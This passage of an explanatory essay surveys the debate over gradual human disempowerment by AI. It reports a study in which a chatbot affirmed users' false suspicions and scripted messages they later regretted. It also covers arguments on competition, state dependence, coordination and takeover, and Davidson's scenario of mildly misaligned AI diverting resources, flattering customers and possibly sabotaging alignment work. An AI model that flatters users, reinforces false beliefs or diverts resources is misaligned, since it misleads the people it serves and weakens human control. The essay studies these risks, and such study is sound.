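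The chatbot more often agreed with users' existing suspicions, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and seldom made up false beliefs itself. In other conversations, it scripted romantic messages word for word and advised users when to send them. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but the study did not establish why. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. The people leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users may have left ratings to complain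 about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users showed signs of having acted or made judgements against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. This is a problem for Davidson's objection, at least in the short term, because people may learn from a message that ruins a relationship, but someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know there is anything to learn.

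Companies could make matters worse by training chatbots to earn high ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them and is used to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers this way neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering ones by much.

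These findings describe something far short of a society losing its influence. Someone who lets Claude write her love letters still works, pays taxes and votes, so her employer and her government need her as much as before. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

They try to connect the two through competition at work. Before people compete with AI systems acting alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in these teams let AI distort their judgement, and the teams still won because they were faster or more capable, more and more important work would depart from human values even though people were still taking part in it.

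For that to happen, the distortions would have to push work in a consistent direction, since unrelated errors would partly cancel out. There is some evidence of such a push. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), whom Sharma and colleagues cite, found that when people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, it shifted the opinions in their texts. The conversation data support the workplace argument less, because the potential for distortion was highest in private life and very low in software development, where people already do paid work with AI. A more direct test would be to give the same job to people with and without AI and check whose work better matched the values they had stated beforehand.

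## Whether people could notice and reverse the loss

### Why one system might not correct another

Economies, states and cultures normally restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, voters remove governments, and public opinion can ruin a brand. If the economy stopped serving people, the state could step in. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, partly because one system's influence over another can be used just as well for harmful ends. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their profits to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking.

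A remedy can also shift the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the government for income while it no longer depends on them for revenue. It can cut payments to a group that annoys it, and the group has no taxes or labour to withhold in return. Only elections, courts and officials then protect the payments, and automation weakens those too.

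Duvenaud took the case further in August 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that if a state payment is people's only income, the best way to get richer is to campaign for a bigger share for their own group. Unemployed people would have plenty of time to do so. A government can tolerate blocked roads when most protesters have to be at work on Monday, but perhaps not when a third of the population is free to protest every day. It would then restrict protest, and it would no longer have an economic reason to let people move about freely. Citizens might support the restrictions, since one group's gain could be another's loss. Duvenaud concedes that citizens could instead campaign together for larger payments to everyone.

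Davidson's proposal to give everyone capital would spare people this yearly contest, but the state would still have to protect their property. He asks why that protection would matter more than it does today. In the comments on Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, someone answering for Kulveit replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Property rights would therefore need to be much more secure than they are now, which is difficult but not impossible.

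Cultural remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that filters harmful AI content also gains power over what citizens hear about the state. Giving voters more direct power would protect them from officials, but AI-made culture that persuaded voters would then have more influence over policy.

People also cannot count on one of the three systems (the economy, culture and the state) staying healthy while the others fail, because similar incentives affect them all. AI companies profit from weaker regulation, governments want AI's military and economic benefits, and some people with AI partners want others to stop disapproving of these relationships.

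Davidson asks why the three systems, which start out in fairly good shape, would not reinforce one another and stay that way. Interdependence by itself can amplify a change in either direction. For the argument to hold, something must push the systems the wrong way, and the pressure to replace people must be stronger than whatever corrects it.

### Whether anyone would resist

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was far from convinced. He says an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because their members don't collude well enough. Cowen sees no reason to think AI systems would do better, since those in China and America are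 unlikely to work together, and rich people rarely collude across borders either. Developers were already copying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek very cheaply, so he expects many people to own AI, with "checks and balances forever".

The thesis doesn't depend on collusion, however, because competing firms already have enough reason to replace people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that competition among AI systems makes the problem harder, because people would have to act together to stop a process that benefits each of them. He notes that humans check one another's power all the time, but this doesn't help monkeys.

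Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. If many people own capable AI systems that do as they are told, it isn't obvious what the owners have lost. Mowshowitz thinks the paper needs the extra premise that competition will push owners to let AI act on its own. But those owners could still benefit if the AI is loyal, as in Davidson's example of the unsupervised business.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that the position paper models only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters campaigned for limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

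Nobody knows the real rates, but a simple calculation with assumed ones shows how much the missing feedback could matter. Suppose automation adds one point of misalignment to each system every year, and each system also picks up 5% of the others' average. If protest, regulation and elections remove 10% a year, misalignment levels off at 20 points, because the net 5% correction then cancels the yearly addition. If systems instead pick up 10% and these corrections remove only 5%, misalignment passes 20 points in the fifteenth year and keeps accelerating.

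Conflict makes a smooth decline less likely, but people could lose the conflict. The January version mentions revolt but predicts that AI surveillance and policing will prevent it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes lose their force as employers need fewer people, so resistance would probably have to succeed early. In Duvenaud's account, mass protest leads governments to restrict freedom.

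Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as the paper puts it, because countries differ. The European Union's welfare systems may absorb job losses better than America's, and China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. These differences would help only if the countries that protected human influence could withstand competition from those that didn't.

### Whether leaders would lose power too

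Davidson's central objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He argues that a president with a truthful AI adviser would learn that she was about to lose power and would want to prevent it. She would need to coordinate only with the dozens of people who run the leading AI companies and the dominant countries, such as the United States and China. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

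He compares the leaders' position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two leaders choose each year whether to limit AI's role or race. If both limit it, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, that leader gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single year, each leader gains more by racing, whatever the other does. Over many years, each can threaten to race every year after the other first races. If a leader values each year at δ times the year before, limiting AI every year is worth 3/(1 − δ), while racing is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Limiting AI is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more, so even fairly impatient leaders could keep the agreement.

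The threat fails if cheating is hard to detect, or if a one-year lead is enough to win for good. Davidson raises the detection problem himself. A country might want its own AI to inspect a rival's code and training data before trusting the rival's AI to keep an agreement, but the rival could refuse for fear of giving away secrets.

One of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, added that leaders could fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. They might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before AI takes over their domain. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, who would need power now to have any later.

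Kulveit replied by asking whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. If it served the state as an institution, the president might come to approve whatever the AI proposed. He compared this to Britain, where officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in it. Davidson wondered why officeholders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

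Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through violence. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the comparison suggests that AI would seize a few countries by force and others would then surrender peacefully, which is much closer to the usual takeover story.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it will be enough, since people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments might also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow citizens only restricted versions. The controls that stop a chatbot from helping to build a bomb, which few people would object to, could also stop it from helping to organise an effective protest. Such restrictions would leave officials in charge, which fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated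 power better than the paper's prediction that everyone loses.

Gradual disempowerment and power concentration might feel much the same to most people, but they call for different remedies. Limits on what any one leader can do would help against power concentration, but would do little if competition were forcing every leader to give up control.

### Davidson's best case for the thesis

Davidson also tried to make the thesis as convincing as he could. In his version, the AI does not seek power but is somewhat misaligned, like a fund manager who gets good returns and spends some of them on his own projects. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete to deploy it.

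People who tolerate the waste get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI deserves its own resources or should succeed humanity. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that would tell them what they are losing. Cautious investors keep some control, but their share shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to cooperate to stop this, and they have little selfish reason to try because they aren't going to die.

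Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die off, and he expects people to live much longer. He also doubts that mild misalignment would last. Millions of AI systems could spend years working on the problem at more than 100 times human speed. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

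He allows that alignment might stay difficult. One of the authors expects a related problem, that a technical solution will exist but companies will refuse to use it because the safer AI performs so much worse. Davidson would count this as misalignment, while the authors would count it as evidence that competition can keep a technical solution from being used. Both descriptions seem fair.

### Handing over control, and waiting

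Davidson also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that leaving them in charge once AI is well aligned and far more capable would be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks a good future probably involves handing over most decisions, as long as people would approve of the results if the AI asked them, but he worries that competition will bring about a handover that nobody would have approved.

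Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow loss would give people time to understand it and use AI to fix it, while a coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to stop. Mowshowitz sees some sense in this. Asking AI to solve alignment means relying on it before anyone knows whether to trust it. Gradual disempowerment is a problem for the period after that, when people could ask AI they had reason to trust. He thinks this "could work", but he wouldn't want it as the main plan, because by then people may already have taken steps they can't undo, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

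The process might also be quick. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's summary of the paper, which suggests five to ten years. Duvenaud describes a period when people still have influence but coordinate badly. AI should make coordination easier, but people's influence may be shrinking at the same time. Waiting is safe only if coordination improves before people lose too much influence.

### What Duvenaud's estimate covers

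In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual loss of control, but Duvenaud gave a single figure for both. He thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment and ends with a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how likely the paper's scenario is.

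By doom, he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, which doesn't require extinction. He would include a world in which people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs, and a world full of other beings with wonderful lives, if they had replaced his family and most of humanity. If he counted the second world as good, his estimate would fall to 5–10%, roughly the chance he gives to a single stable power ruling with mostly wrong values. Someone who agreed with all his predictions but saw that world as good could therefore give a figure about a tenth as large.

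### What people could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response but stress that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. One is to measure how much influence people are losing, for example by recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They concede that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its people. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do if the measurements showed a problem.

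Some of this work has begun. At the time of the Wiblin interview, Deger Turan and others were trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud said that the ideas were very hard to quantify, because researchers must define what a group wants and work out what would have happened otherwise. He was also working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, on language models trained only on text from before a date such as 1930. Researchers could test methods of getting such a model to predict the headlines of 1940, then use the best methods with a current model to forecast the 2030s. The later study of Claude conversations measured only a chatbot's effect on individual users.

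Governments could also limit AI's influence, for example by requiring people to oversee critical decisions. The authors expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that give up AI's benefits may fall behind countries whose people have less power. Mowshowitz adds that the people overseeing AI may not understand its decisions well enough to object, and may lose their jobs if they slow it down.

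Developers could strengthen people's influence by building AI delegates like the ones Davidson wants for every citizen. But the authors concede that more influence might not produce better results. Direct democracy, for instance, could leave the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. Delegates would also help little if governments prevented them from being fully loyal to their users.

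The most ambitious proposal is "ecosystem alignment", which means aligning whole systems of people and AI. The authors call for research on it and admit that they lack a compelling picture of what success would look like. One practical way to start is to build miniature villages or economies out of language models and see which arrangements stay stable. Duvenaud welcomes this work but calls the simulations "ridiculously oversimplified".

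### When the loss would be irreversible

The paper warns of a permanent loss of influence but gives no test for when the loss has become permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps to supply one by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a group must be able to change its goals, find out what is happening, decide what to do and carry out its decisions. It also needs enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and the parts of its system must work towards compatible ends. People could meet these conditions without directly controlling any AI.

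Control also exists at different levels. Suppose a city lets AI run its buses until nobody at the council can write a timetable. The city has lost low-level control, but it keeps higher-level control if residents can still get cheaper fares when they decide they want them. The loss is much more serious if residents can no longer change what the system is for, and it is irreversible if they also have no way to regain that ability.

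Chin and colleagues cite Stix and colleagues (2025), who assess loss of control by its severity and persistence. A severe loss can be temporary, as when a war wrecks a country's institutions and its people rebuild them within a decade. But relative disempowerment could be permanent even if people lived comfortably.

People could pass the point of no return long before they suffered much harm. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast from the researcher known as Davidad that put extinction 10–20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. Mowshowitz found this plausible and thought the point might already have passed. Such claims are hard to check while nobody is trying to take control back. A government could partly test them by taking one function, such as assessing taxes, back from AI for a month and seeing whether its staff still had the skills, records and legal authority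 to do the work. If they failed but the government could still hire and train replacements, the loss would be reversible.
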